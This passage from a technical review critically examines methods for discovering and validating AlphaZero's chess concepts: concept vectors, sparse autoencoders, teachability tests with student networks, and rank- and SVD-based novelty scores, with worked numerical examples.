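Fitting the data proves little, so the method needs to be tested on held-out data. This is easy for human concepts. Schut and colleagues set aside some of the labelled examples (20% in the main text of the preprint, 10% in its appendix), found the vector from the rest, and counted how many of the held-out inequalities it satisfied. A vector in a random direction would satisfy about half.

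| Human concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a piece | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish's evaluation terms | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings, by family | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Openings, by individual line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The piece concepts are the easiest. For each type of piece except the king, Schut and colleagues took 100 positions with that piece from grandmaster games and removed it to make 100 counterexamples. The network receives the location of every piece as input, so a high score mainly confirms that the optimisation works and that the information is still present in the last layers.

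For Stockfish's terms, the researchers calculated each term for 30,000 positions from human games. They counted the top 5% as containing the concept and the rest as lacking it. This is a harder test, because a position just below the cut-off counts as a negative example even though it has nearly as much of the concept as one just above.

The scores vary widely around the average of 0.76. In the appendix's results for layer 19, all three scores for White's mobility are 1.0. Terms like this one, which describe one side, average 0.84. Terms that describe the difference between White and Black average only 0.65, not far above chance.

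Some of the low scores are probably due more to the labels than to AlphaZero. The six endgame terms for queens and space all have the same scores, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the four layers, which would be unlikely for six different concepts. The most likely explanation is that Stockfish gives no endgame points for these features, so every position scored zero and the division into top and bottom was arbitrary. Leaving these terms out raises the average at layer 19 from 0.76 to 0.79.

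The combined middlegame and endgame score for White's king safety is 0.0 at layer 19 and 1.0 at the other three layers, which is strange because even a useless vector should get about half the comparisons right. A zero vector would score 0.0 if ties counted as failures, so the solver may have returned one here.

The Strategic Test Suite is the closest of these tests to the search for new concepts. Schut and colleagues used 14 of its 15 themes, leaving out one whose file had formatting problems. Each theme has 100 positions and the moves that solve them. AlphaZero searched every position, and the inequalities compared its chosen rollout with a subpar one to a depth of 5, as they do for AlphaZero's own games. The appendix's scores for individual themes at layer 19 average 99%, but the table reports 92%, and the preprint does not explain the difference.

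Schut and colleagues also tested how few examples the method needs. For the piece concepts, ten were often enough to come close to the accuracy of the full set, averaged over ten repetitions. The strategic themes required between ten and 25. This is compatible with the argument that a few comparisons leave the vector almost undetermined, because two vectors can differ in thousands of directions and still agree on typical chess positions if the positions hardly vary in those directions. The labelled examples of a theme also come from different games, whereas 45 comparisons within one search tree involve closely related positions and contain much less independent information.

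### What the held-out score leaves open

Something other than the themes could explain the score of 0.92. In every comparison, one line is better than the other for the player to move, by at least 0.20 in value. A vector that measured only how well that player stands would satisfy most of the inequalities for knight outposts, open files and king activity. Such a vector may well exist near the network's output, because the network has to calculate a value.

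Gupta and Narayanan describe a similar failure in image recognition. In one dataset, all the vertical lines were red and all the horizontal ones green, so a network that had learned to tell them apart by orientation still appeared to depend on colour. In the chess test, a theme and a better result occur together in the same way.

A simple check would be to apply each theme's vector to the other themes' puzzles. If the vector for knight outposts did just as well on open files, it would not be specific to knight outposts. The preprint reports no such check for the held-out scores. The static tests have less of this problem because they compare positions by their content rather than by AlphaZero's preference, but they are also less like the search for new concepts.

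### Amplifying a concept

To test whether a vector influences AlphaZero's moves, Schut and colleagues changed the activations of one layer in the direction of the vector and let the rest of the network continue from there. The altered activations are

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z. The fraction ‖z‖/‖v‖ stretches or shrinks the concept vector to the length of the original activations. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original to replace, and β sets the strength of the concept that replaces it.

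They used the strategic puzzles again, and counted a puzzle as solved if the policy's top move, without any search, was among the listed solutions. They measured the relative change in the number of solved puzzles at layers 18, 19 and 23. Amplifying a theme's vector could increase the number of that theme's puzzles the policy solved, and the vectors with the highest held-out scores produced the largest gains.

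This is better evidence than a held-out score because it shows an effect on AlphaZero's moves, but the size of the intervention makes that effect harder to interpret. Schut and colleagues settled on β = 0.01. With α = 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a scaled concept vector only 1% as long as the halved activations. Most of the change is therefore shrinkage, which may affect the chosen move by itself because later layers add constants that do not shrink.

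More accurate vectors led to larger gains, which the shrinking cannot explain because it is the same for every vector. Results for a random vector of the same length, or for a vector for a different theme, would have been useful, but the preprint reports neither. A vector for a generally better position might also help the policy with all kinds of puzzles.

When Schut and colleagues tuned β, the strength of the push, on two of the themes, the policy head's score (apparently the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over several values of α) fell from 59.4 at β = 0.01 to 58.6 at 0.1, 47.8 at 1 and 40.3 at 2. If the vector contained little besides the concept, one might expect a larger β to bring a larger gain before the score fell. The vectors may point only roughly towards something useful for their puzzles, and a large step in that direction may take the activations far from those produced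 in training.

### From labelled to unlabelled concepts

These tests show that the optimisation can recover directions for concepts that humans have already named. It must be able to do this before we can trust it to find new concepts, but the new concepts differ from the labelled ones in important ways.

Chess experts grouped the examples of each human theme. When the method looks for a new concept, nobody has established that AlphaZero's preferences have a common reason, and the solver returns a vector whether or not they do. On labelled data, a failure shows up as a low held-out score, as with many of Stockfish's terms. For a new concept, there are no further labelled positions to test the vector on.

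The human concepts may also be unusually easy to capture with a linear vector, because players have named ideas that recur often and look similar each time. Humans may have missed other ideas because they are rare or depend on an intricate combination of features. The accuracy on knight outposts is weak evidence of how well the method would capture those ideas.

If the method had failed its tests on pieces and openings, there would have been no reason to take its new vectors seriously. Because it passed, the new vectors are candidates, but whether each one represents a usable idea depends on its effect on positions outside the search tree that produced it.

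### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels in a different way. It learns a large collection of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations of many positions at once. For each position, it first calculates a list of non-negative numbers f, one for each direction, and then tries to rebuild the original activations h by adding the directions together in those amounts. In the notation of Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, the training minimises

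‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards the use of few directions for any one position. *Position* (2025), an article that argues for using these autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, points out that the dictionary can have more directions than the layer has activations. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list. A sparse one may produce a longer list, but nearly all of it is zero.

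"Sparse" has two meanings here. A sparse concept vector has few non-zero entries, so the concept depends on few activations. In a sparse autoencoder, a direction can involve every activation in the layer, but only a few directions are active in each position. The autoencoder's kind of sparsity suits a network that spreads each idea over many activations. Schut and colleagues' method would work poorly for such an idea because its vector would have a large norm.

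The two methods also use different amounts of data. A direction in a dictionary has to help reconstruct activations from many positions, so chance features of a single search tree have little influence on it. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, so many of the directions it learns may be unrelated to why AlphaZero chose a move, which the inequalities of Schut and colleagues target directly.

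Poupart tried to combine the advantages of both, using Leela Chess Zero. Each input joined the activations of a starting position to those of a later position, taken either from a good line or from a worse one. Poupart divided the dictionary into common features c, which should describe the starting position, and differentiating features d, which should describe what sets the lines apart. An extra term in the training enforced the division:

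‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The signs + and − again stand for the good line and the worse one. The first part is small when the common features have similar values in both lines. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the second part is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both lines.

The dictionary had 2,048 features for activations of dimension 256. On average, about 73 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction had an R² of 0.81, so it lost roughly a fifth of the variation. Among the examples that Poupart selected, one feature seemed to mark safe places for the king and another seemed to mark threats involving a rook. Others were not useful as concepts. One responded mostly to the corner square a1 across varied positions, and another was active on almost every square in a particular line and inactive elsewhere, like an entry in a lookup table.

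Poupart also trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a good line or a worse one. The probe's F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. It was 0.57 with the differentiating features, 0.54 with the common ones and 0.58 with all of them. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the differentiating features hardly separated good lines from bad ones as they were supposed to.

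Schut and colleagues' strategic vectors may merely measure which line is better. The failure of Poupart's probe makes this somewhat less likely, because the probe should have done well if a network had one clear linear direction for "better line". But the explanation remains possible because Poupart sampled the lines from the network's raw outputs rather than from a full tree search, so many of the "worse" lines may have been good. The autoencoder may also have lost the relevant direction in the part of the activations it did not reconstruct.

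Later work has made more progress on improving the dictionaries than on recognising new concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has captured anything about chess, so the paper also measures how well each dictionary's best features match 93 labelled chess concepts, and keeps the dictionary with the highest total. This is sensible for steering the network with known concepts, but it biases the search for unknown ones because it favours dictionaries that match concepts humans have already labelled.

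The most thorough attempt so far is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026). They studied a recent transformer version of Leela that plays at grandmaster level without search. They replaced the network's components with sparse approximations to follow how features in one layer affect features in the next. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Features from the two kinds of replacement component averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

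Lin and colleagues also changed the network's choice of move by changing single features. In one position White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Switching off a feature that detected White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had nearly the same effect (91.7%), which is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. Another feature represented the squares that Black's rook defends. When they copied it onto h7, as if the rook protected that square, the probability dropped to 9.3%. These interventions are much more specific than the amplification experiment, where the predicted effect was only a better score on a set of puzzles.

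To check what a feature means, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for it and compared the squares where the feature was active with those that fit the rule. The feature for an enemy knight matched its rule perfectly. Another feature seemed to mark squares from which the enemy queen threatened mate in one. Of the squares where it was active, 67% fit the rule, but it was active on only 10% of all the squares that did. They suspect that the network divides the idea more finely than their rule does. They argue that their method can reveal features that match no predefined human concept, but they could verify only features for which someone could write a rule, and they could not interpret some of the others.

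Comparing continuations can also work without looking inside the network. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) has a language model look for properties that appear in the continuation of one move but not in that of another. The paper scores each explanation by how well its motifs generalize to new positions, and its procedure nearly tripled the average score compared with asking the model directly to explain the move. The explanations are in ordinary language, so players can use them immediately, but the method is limited to ideas that a language model can put into words. A concept vector doesn't have this limit, but it comes without a description of what it means.

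## Testing whether a concept can be taught to another network

Because a new concept has no labelled positions, Schut and colleagues test whether its vector is useful for teaching. They use the vector to select a set of positions, train a weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and test it on the others.

The vectors need such a test because most of them were each derived from a single position. Each of the 3,974 selected positions had its own optimisation problem, as Schut explains in the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025). If a vector describes nothing outside the search tree of its original position, examples chosen with it should not help a student in new positions.

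### Finding prototypes

A prototype is a position that exemplifies a concept. To find prototypes, the researchers sampled 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and ran the search on each. A position counts as a prototype if, at every depth, its chosen and subpar rollouts satisfy the same kind of inequalities that produced the concept's vector.

Almost any vector will have prototypes in this sense. A random vector satisfies a single comparison about half the time. If five comparisons were independent, it would satisfy all of them in one position out of 32, or about 940 of the 30,000. Neighbouring positions in a line resemble each other, so the real number could be higher. So finding prototypes for a vector doesn't show that those prototypes share an idea.

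Schut and colleagues split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They argue that testing on held-out positions rules out memorisation. This is true of exact positions, but two positions a move or two apart in the same game can have nearly the same pieces on the same squares and call for the same plan. If the sample came from the 1,308 games used to find the vectors, it contains about 23 positions per game. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions putting all positions from a game in the same set, so some test positions may closely resemble training positions.

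### Choosing the student

The student has to understand chess without knowing the concept. A network with random parameters would not do, because chess is too complex to learn from a small set of prototypes. Schut and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero and estimate what it knows from how often it agrees with the final network, the teacher:

overlap = (test positions where both policies have the same top move) / (all test positions)

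The student is the latest checkpoint that agrees with AlphaZero on less than 20% of a concept's test prototypes when neither network uses search. For example, if the checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps agree with AlphaZero on 17%, 26% and 40% of the prototypes, the student is the one at 16,000 steps.

Low agreement doesn't always mean that the student lacks the concept. The student may have found a different move that is just as good, or it may have learned the concept but missed a simple tactic. The second possibility is serious here because the published training curves all start from the checkpoint at 16,000 steps. In the training run that Kramnik assessed, the network at that stage still evaluated material only crudely. A student at that level still has a lot of ordinary chess to learn before it needs concepts that grandmasters don't know.

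The researchers also measure the starting level and the later improvement on the same test set. Suppose a checkpoint would agree with AlphaZero on 25% of a very large set of prototypes. On a test set of 40, it would still score below 20% about 18% of the time by chance. After such a low score, any retraining that changed its moves would tend to raise the score, which can exaggerate the gain. The effect is much smaller in a comparison between two students that start from the same checkpoint and are tested on the same prototypes.

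### Training the student

Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its policy closer to the teacher's on the training prototypes. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher that gives each move a the probability p(a) and a student that gives it q(a), the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

summed over all legal moves. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.88 − 0.18 − 0.11, or about 0.58. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, it falls to about 0.02. Because the teacher's probabilities weight the sum, the student loses most by neglecting a move that the teacher strongly favours.

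The loss is the sum of these divergences over the training set. Schut trained each student for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The preprint's appendix gives five epochs. The researchers then measured the overlap on the test prototypes again.

The student is trained only on starting positions and the teacher's probabilities for the next move, without the rollouts that define the concept or the result of AlphaZero's search. It therefore doesn't learn exactly what the vector describes. The vector is derived from the search's preferences, and the search sometimes selects a different move from the one the policy rates highest. In those positions, the student learns to imitate a move that AlphaZero would not play.

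### Results

In the published comparison, Schut and colleagues trained one student network on a concept's prototypes and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They trained both to match the teacher's policy, then tested each on unseen prototypes and on random positions.

| Student trained on | Tested on the concept's prototypes | Tested on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's prototypes | Largest gain | Smaller gain |
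| Random positions | Much less than after concept training | Much less than after concept training |

The researchers also compared the students with later checkpoints of AlphaZero. After 50 epochs on a small set of prototypes, a student agreed with the teacher on the test prototypes as often as a checkpoint that had trained for another 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The preprint and the thesis give 10,000 to 100,000. The paper's range fits the published curves better, because for the six concepts plotted in the thesis, the matching checkpoints lie between 64,000 and 256,000 steps, or 48,000 to 240,000 beyond the student's starting point.

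At 4,096 positions a step, even 48,000 steps amount to nearly 200 million positions, and the student needs far fewer. Much of the difference comes from having a fully trained teacher. During self-play, a weak network has to find better moves through its own search and improve at the whole of chess. The student copies a policy that has already been through this process, and the comparison counts only its moves on one type of position.

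The matching checkpoints also make it unclear what the students learned. Schut and colleagues were looking for ideas that AlphaZero learned late, after step 512,000. Yet the best student in these plots only reached the level of a checkpoint at 256,000 steps, which should not have had those ideas. The whole improvement could consist of things that AlphaZero learned midway through training. But overlap is an average, so a student might have picked up the late idea while still going wrong elsewhere for simpler reasons, and we can't determine from the curves which happened.

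### The vectors that did not pass

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the reduction to choosing a student with an overlap below 0.2, and the main text of their paper sets no minimum improvement for a vector to pass. A large reduction would also be expected if most vectors fitted only the positions they came from.

If the initial-overlap requirement removed most of the vectors, the survivors are mainly those whose prototypes are hard for an early network. Their survival would then be weak evidence that anyone can learn from them, although the published curves show that a student can in at least six cases. If the improvement requirement removed most of the vectors, the survivors may include useless ones that passed by chance. A test that wrongly passed 5% of useless vectors would let through a larger share than the 2.4% that survived, so the survivors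 are good evidence of real concepts only if the test was much stricter than that. Retesting them on fresh prototypes would have shown how many had passed by luck, but Schut and colleagues report no such check.

### What the random positions rule out

A student might improve simply because its teacher is much stronger. The random positions control for this, since both students imitate the same teacher but only one learns much. Schut and colleagues took these positions from AlphaZero's games rather than human ones so that the student trained on them would not have worse or less familiar examples. According to the appendix of their preprint, they selected the positions using a random vector. If so, selecting positions with an arbitrary vector isn't enough to produce the larger gain.

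The control also weakens the objection that the concept vectors may measure only how good a player's position is. Scores along such a vector would be higher in the better line almost every time, so nearly every position would be a prototype. Training on its prototypes would then be much like training on random positions and should give no advantage.

Surprisingly, the student trained on prototypes did better than the student trained on random positions even when both were tested on random positions. Schut takes this to mean that concept training improves the student's play more generally. Part of the gain is therefore not specific to the concept, and the difference between the two students on the concept's prototypes includes this general benefit. The prototypes may be better teaching material. For instance, they might include more positions where one move is clearly best, which would make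 the teacher's policy more informative.

Subtracting the advantage on random positions from the advantage on prototypes isolates the part that is specific to the concept. For example, if concept training beats random training by 25 percentage points on prototypes and by 15 on random positions, ten points are specific to the concept. The preprint doesn't report this subtraction, but it does report that concept training led to a smaller gain on random positions than on prototypes, which suggests that part of the advantage is specific to the concept.

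Schut and colleagues do make a similar calculation elsewhere. They built a graph that links concepts when the presence of one helps predict the presence of the other. To check the links, they trained a student on one concept and tested it on five linked concepts and five unlinked ones. They subtracted the score of a student trained on random positions from each result, in case the linked concepts were easier to learn. The remaining gain was significantly larger on linked concepts than on unlinked ones for both training concepts they plotted.

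This is the best evidence in the study that students learn something more specific than how to play better chess in general, but it doesn't show what they learn. Linked concepts tend to occur in the same positions, so their prototypes may share an opening or a pawn structure, and a student could learn which moves usually work there. A stricter control would use positions of the same type that don't satisfy the concept's inequalities. If students learned as much from those, the vector would be useful only for selecting a type of position.

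### Moves without the vector

Even a perfect result would support the vector only indirectly, because teachability is a property of the positions the vector selects. The student never receives the vector itself, and the researchers do not report whether a similar direction appears in the student's activations after training. Any other vector that selected the same prototypes would have the same teachability. There will usually be many such vectors, since a few comparisons leave most of a vector's direction undetermined.

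*Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) uses concepts more directly, as the training signal for a second network. It studies NeuroSAT, a network that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. A simpler network with a different architecture could not learn this task with NeuroSAT's usual loss, but it could with a loss defined by the concepts found in NeuroSAT.

One could also test the learner's grasp of the concept directly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking people to predict whether a machine's concept is present in a new chess position. It recommends practical measures, such as a player's Elo rating, for cases where nobody can look up the right answer. For AlphaZero's concepts, though, anyone with the network can find the answer by calculating the weighted sum. A student network or a grandmaster could compare two lines and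 pick the one with more of the concept. Agreement on moves is easier to measure and closer to what chess players care about, but a learner can find the right move without using the concept.

### A student from the same family

The teacher is the student network after further training, so the two have the same architecture. Research on language models shows how much difference such a relationship can make. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to favour a particular animal and had them generate sequences of numbers. They then trained students on these numbers and measured how much more likely the students became to name that animal.

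When the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, 97% of the students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared origin was not necessary for transfer, but it made the transfer far stronger. Tang and colleagues summarise an earlier theoretical explanation that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs on any data moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher.

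Something similar may happen in AlphaZero. Imitating the teacher on one kind of position could move the student's parameters closer to the teacher's overall, which would help explain the improvement on random positions. This effect alone cannot explain why the student trained on prototypes learned more than the one trained on random positions, since both started from the same checkpoint. But the result may still depend on the student's relationship to the teacher. The student already represents positions in much the same way as the teacher, so a small adjustment may be enough to reproduce a preference that would be hard for a differently built network to learn. Training Leela Chess Zero or a transformer on the same prototypes would test this.

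Tang and colleagues also found that some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students, and others the reverse. A vector that fails the test with one checkpoint might therefore pass with another.

Humans are further from AlphaZero than any of these networks. The student goes through its prototypes 50 times and receives a probability for every legal move, whereas a grandmaster sees four puzzles per concept with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and can work out why a move is good. Schut accepts that teaching another AI and teaching people may differ inherently. The study uses the student only as a filter and leaves the final validation to the grandmasters. Their results can show that some of the concepts that passed the filter are learnable, but not that the filter helped, because none of their puzzles came from the vectors it rejected.

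## Testing whether a concept is new to humans

A concept that every grandmaster knows can pass the teachability test, because the student networks still have a lot of ordinary chess to learn. Schut and colleagues therefore need separate evidence that the concepts that pass belong to M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has.

A concept might count as new because AlphaZero learned it late in training, because it is missing from the games people have played, or because people don't understand it. Only a concept people don't understand belongs in M−H, but human understanding is the hardest of the three to measure. Schut and colleagues measure the other two. They take their concepts from positions where AlphaZero and an earlier version of it choose different moves, and they compare the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on grandmasters' games.

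### Concepts learned late

If the earlier version of AlphaZero had not learned a concept after 512,000 training steps, the concept is probably difficult. Schut and colleagues call the concepts from this stage complex by construction, but they accept that this does not make them new to humans.

A concept that AlphaZero learns late in training may not even be complex. Training rewards whatever improves the network's predictions over many positions, so the network tends to learn common patterns first. It could be late to learn a simple trick in a rare endgame only because few training positions contain it. The earlier and final policies may also disagree without the final network having learned a new idea. The final network has spent longer imitating the search, and in some positions it may have only learned the result of a long calculation.

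AlphaZero also learns familiar concepts at very different times in training. McGrath and colleagues found that king safety became useful for predicting the network's value output well after material did. Someone who tested only for late learning at that stage would have picked out king safety, even though chess textbooks commonly cover it.

AlphaZero also doesn't learn chess in the order people did. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone plays the same move and 4.32 bits when all 20 legal first moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's policy started at 4.32 bits and fell to an average of 2.86. Recorded human games became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

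The Berlin defence is one of the two replies in the Ruy Lopez on which AlphaZero's training runs disagreed. Human experts long considered it slightly inferior and came to appreciate it only recently. One AlphaZero run adopted it after about 100,000 of its million steps. A filter that keeps only concepts learned late in training would have excluded the Berlin in that run, although humans had missed its merits for most of chess history. Filtering for late learning is a sensible way to avoid spending effort on elementary concepts, but it can let through old ideas and exclude new ones.

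### Counting directions in two sets of games

To find out where in the network new concepts might be, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set and each layer, they stacked the activations into a matrix with one row per position and one column per activation, and computed its rank.

The rank is the number of independent directions in the data. Suppose a layer has three activations, and three positions produce (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The third is the sum of the first two, so it adds no new direction, and the rank is 2. A fourth position with (0, 0, 1) would raise the rank to 3, which is the maximum because the layer has only three dimensions.

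| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last residual block) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The representations of AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than those of human games at layer 19 and about 3.5% more at layer 23. Schut and colleagues took this as a sign that these layers may represent concepts that human games lack, and searched for new concepts there.

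The input row serves as a control. AlphaZero's games are longer than human games and might contain a wider range of positions, which could raise the rank in every layer without any new concept. If so, the rank should also be higher at the input, where the network has not yet computed anything. But it is slightly lower there, so Schut and colleagues attribute the differences in the later layers to other factors.

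This control is weaker than it looks, because the input rank depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares rather than on how they combine. For example, a position could be described by two numbers, the first being 1 if there is a knight on f5 and the second being 1 if there is a queen on g4, and each being 0 otherwise. A sample containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2, and adding a position with both pieces, (1, 1), leaves the rank at 2. If a later layer keeps both numbers and computes a third that is 1 only when both pieces are present, the smaller sample still has rank 2 but the larger one has rank 3. More varied combinations of pieces can therefore raise the rank inside the network while the input rank stays the same.

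The input ranks may also have been close to their limit. A single board allows 736 combinations of piece type, side and square (pawns cannot stand on the first or last rank), and the ranks were 730 and 728, even though the input has room for eight successive boards. It seems that the count covered little beyond the current board and that nearly every combination occurred in both samples. If so, greater variety in AlphaZero's games could hardly have raised the rank in this row.

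### From directions to concepts

Schut and colleagues call the rank an informal proxy for the number of concepts. One concept may take up several directions, and a layer can also mix several concepts in one direction, so the 412 extra directions at layer 19 are not 412 extra concepts. For example, a threat to the queen might take up several directions if the network represents it differently on different squares. Every direction also adds one to the rank, however rarely it occurs. If a thousand positions lie in a plane and one lies just outside it, that one position adds as much to the rank as all the variation along one axis of the plane.

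Calculating the rank in practice also requires a cut-off below which variation counts as zero, since rounding errors alone can create tiny extra directions. The paper's main text gives neither the cut-off nor the variation between samples. Computing the rank for two separate samples of grandmaster games would have shown whether a difference of 5% is unusual. Schut and colleagues chose 17,184 positions to exceed the number of activations, so the sample size does not cap the rank. But rare situations would still be missing from a sample of this size, and a larger one might narrow or widen the gap.

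If the ranks are accurate, at least 412 directions in AlphaZero's activations at layer 19 lie outside everything the human sample produced. The true number could be much larger. The two ranks add up to 16,126, less than 16,384, so the two sets of directions could in principle have no overlap, though they surely overlap a great deal because both come from chess positions. Human games probably also contain directions that AlphaZero's games lack. Comparing the two ranks cannot show how many, or whether any particular concept vector lies in the part that only AlphaZero's games reach.

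### The novelty score

For individual concepts, Schut and colleagues measure how well a concept vector can be rebuilt from the main directions of each set of games. They find these directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix Z as

Z = UΣVᵀ

If each row of Z corresponds to a position, the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of activations. The first captures as much of the activations' size as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Σ contains the amount each direction captures. The columns of U describe how strongly each position's activations lie along each direction.

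The paper gives the columns of U as the basis for the concept vectors, which cannot be right if positions are rows. At layer 19, a column of U would have 17,184 entries, one for each position, but a concept vector has 16,384, one for each activation. The columns of V have the right length. Schut and colleagues presumably used those, or stacked the positions as columns, which swaps the roles of U and V. This is an error in notation and doesn't affect the idea.

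Let h₁, …, hₖ be the first k directions from human games and a₁, …, aₖ the first k from AlphaZero's. The novelty score of a concept vector v is

min ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²

where each minimum is over the coefficients, β or γ. Each term is the squared length of whatever part of v the directions fail to reproduce. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reproduce the concept better.

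Suppose a layer has two activations, the concept vector is (0, 1), and k is 1. The main human direction is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the concept vector, so the best coefficient is 0 and the whole vector is left over, with a squared length of 1. AlphaZero's main direction is (0.6, 0.8). The best coefficient is 0.8, which reproduces (0.48, 0.64) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), with a squared length of 0.36. The novelty score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

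Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the best coefficient is always the product of the concept vector with the direction, and the score simplifies to

Σ(v·aᵢ)² − Σ(v·hᵢ)²

In the example, this is again 0.8² − 0² = 0.64. The score therefore compares how much of the concept vector lies along the leading directions of each set.

The score depends on the choice of k. With k = 2 in the example, either set of directions fills the whole plane and reproduces the concept perfectly, so the score drops to 0. Setting k to the rank of each matrix would give AlphaZero more directions than the humans and automatically favour it. Schut and colleagues use the same k for both sides, try various values, and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions do better at every one, so that a concept can't pass because of one convenient choice. This requirement is less demanding than it may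 seem, because the score at k = 200 contains all the terms of the score at k = 100, and a concept that starts with a clear lead will often keep it.

### How selective the filter is

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concept vectors, and the novelty test then removed 27.1% of those that remained. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both, so nearly all the filtering happens before the novelty test.

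A pass rate of 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary concepts would pass. A vector in a random direction, unrelated to either set of games, would have about an even chance of a positive score at any one k, so it would pass at every k at most half the time. The surviving concepts pass more often than that, but there is reason to expect this even if none of them is new. Schut and colleagues derived the vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games, and the optimisation puts weight on activations that vary in those positions. Such vectors should fit AlphaZero's games somewhat better than human games, whatever they represent.

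The main text does not report two comparisons that would help. The first is to calculate the novelty score for vectors of known concepts, such as the knight outposts in the Strategic Test Suite. These vectors ought to fail. The second is to apply the whole search to positions from grandmaster games and count how many of the resulting vectors pass.

The rule also has no minimum score. A concept that AlphaZero's games reproduce only slightly better than human games passes if the advantage holds at every k. Press and Golubev accurately write that the filter keeps features that "appear more clearly" in AlphaZero's games, which is a much weaker condition than being absent from human games.

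AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn as far as h6 to restrict a king that has castled on the kingside. Human players understood this manoeuvre once they saw it, and some had surely played it before. But if it is more common in AlphaZero's games, activations connected with a pawn on h6 will vary more there and will probably contribute more to the leading directions. A concept vector with its weight on those activations could then get a positive score even if the manoeuvre was not new to humans. For a very sparse vector, the score mostly measures how prominent a few activations are in each set.

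The test can also miss a concept that is new to humans if AlphaZero rarely uses it. The leading directions describe what is common in a set of games. A concept that AlphaZero uses once in a thousand games would barely affect them, so neither set's directions would reproduce its vector well, and the sign of the score would be close to arbitrary.

### Reading human games through AlphaZero's network

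Both the rank comparison and the novelty score use AlphaZero's network to process the human games. This puts both sets of games in the same space, which makes them easier to compare, but the human activations are what the network computes for positions that humans reached, not a record of human thinking.

A grandmaster may reach a position where the best plan is a strange regrouping of the pieces, overlook it, and play a natural move instead. If the network has a concept for the regrouping, that concept may be as active in this position as in one from AlphaZero's own games. With enough positions like this, the concept would look well represented in human games, and the filter would reject it even though no human has ever understood it.

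The network may also have no direction for some things that only people know, such as how to exploit an opponent's tiredness. Such ideas would add nothing to the human rank, which would then underestimate the variety of human chess. This doesn't directly affect whether AlphaZero's concepts are new, but it is a reason not to read the ranks as showing that AlphaZero knows 5% more than people do.

Familiarity could have a similar effect, because AlphaZero trained on positions from its own games, and its later layers may make finer distinctions among positions of the kind it saw most often. A network trained on human games might instead produce a higher rank for grandmaster positions. Repeating the comparison with Maia-2, which learned to imitate human players, would test this. If AlphaZero's games still had the higher rank, the difference would be much more likely to come from the games than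 from the network.

### What games leave out

The human sample covers a small part of what people know about chess. Its 17,184 positions are equivalent to about 215 complete games, if an average game lasts 40 moves by each side, whereas McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 games. Even a complete archive of games would leave out well-known ideas that players rejected or never had a chance to use.

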